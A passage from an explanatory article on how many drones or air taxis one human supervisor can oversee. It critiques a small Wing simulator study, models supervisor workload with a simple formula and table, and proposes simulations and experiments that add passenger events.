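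That claim is too strong. All the pilots did the session with more drones second, so practice may have hidden some of the extra work. The study also seems to have been very small, since a plot of eye movements for that session has data from six pilots. A study that compares six people against themselves would usually detect only a very large difference, of about 1.4 standard deviations. And a simulator session with a few kinds of expected events doesn't show what happens when several drones fail in different ways.

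Still, the result is plausible for this kind of work. A supervisor's workload has a part that doesn't depend on the number of aircraft and a part that grows with it:

W = F + a × N

Here W is the share of time the supervisor is busy, F is the share spent on the area as a whole, and a is the share each aircraft adds. Wing's pilots mostly watched the display of crewed aircraft and Wing's own interface. When the weather turned bad, they could pause the whole service, which takes about as long with 25 drones as with 100. In that job a is close to zero, so N, the number of aircraft per supervisor, can be very high.

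The value of a is much larger for an air taxi supervisor because each flight needs its own clearances, and answering passengers would raise it further. The table uses an assumed F of 10%, an assumed limit of 70% on W, and the earlier estimates of 7.9% per aircraft for radio calls and 1.5% for passenger calls. It ignores contingencies.

| Radio work | Highest N with cargo | Highest N if the supervisor also takes passenger calls |
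|---|---|---|
| All calls made by the supervisor | 7 | 6 |
| Software makes nine in ten calls | 75 | 26 |

A test like Wisk's, run at 1:3 under existing procedures, is poorly suited to measuring how passengers affect the supervision limit. The supervisor would be on calls 24% of the time with cargo and 28% with passengers, a difference that a small test could easily miss. Passengers affect the limit much more once software handles most of the radio work.

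In normal service, Wing pilots talk to staff at the launch sites, but Adams and colleagues left this out of their study. That made the simulation easier to control, but it removed the task most like answering a passenger. They plan a second study that would vary factors they expect to affect performance, such as the size and geography of the area. Adding conversations to that study would make it more useful for air taxis too.

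### Adding the cabin to the test

NASA's working group on multi-vehicle operations could do this work. Samantha Emerson, the project's lead scientist at Aptima, the company that runs the group, says that the limits also depend on the surrounding air traffic, the size of the area and the role of the human (Aptima, 2026). One of the group's teams is developing simulations that run a scenario thousands of times to find out when people need to intervene and what goes wrong. An operator could use the simulations before applying to the FAA for approval.

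The team could easily add passenger events to such a simulation by giving each flight a small chance of a medical emergency, a panicking passenger or a smell of smoke. They could then compare the results with the same flights carrying cargo. The simulation would need realistic rates for these events, which could come from the piloted services that Joby and Archer plan.

Tests with real supervisors would have to come next, because passengers might also change how supervisors behave. Someone who knows that there are four people in the cabin may check that aircraft more often, order a landing sooner, or neglect the freighter beside it on the screen. To separate this from the extra work, researchers could give each supervisor the same traffic under three conditions:

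- the aircraft carry crates
- the aircraft carry people who never call
- the aircraft carry people who sometimes call, played by actors

Comparing crates with silent passengers would show the effect of knowing that lives are at stake, and comparing silent with calling passengers would show the effect of the added work. Researchers could run the calling-passenger condition with and without hospitality staff. They should also vary the order of conditions, which the Wing study did not do, and include a high N with most radio calls automated. To detect a moderate difference of half a standard deviation, they would need about 34 supervisors. That is many more than the Wing study seems to have had, but a company planning a national air taxi service could afford it.

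Such a test would probably underestimate the effect of the stakes, because supervisors in a simulator know that nobody can die.
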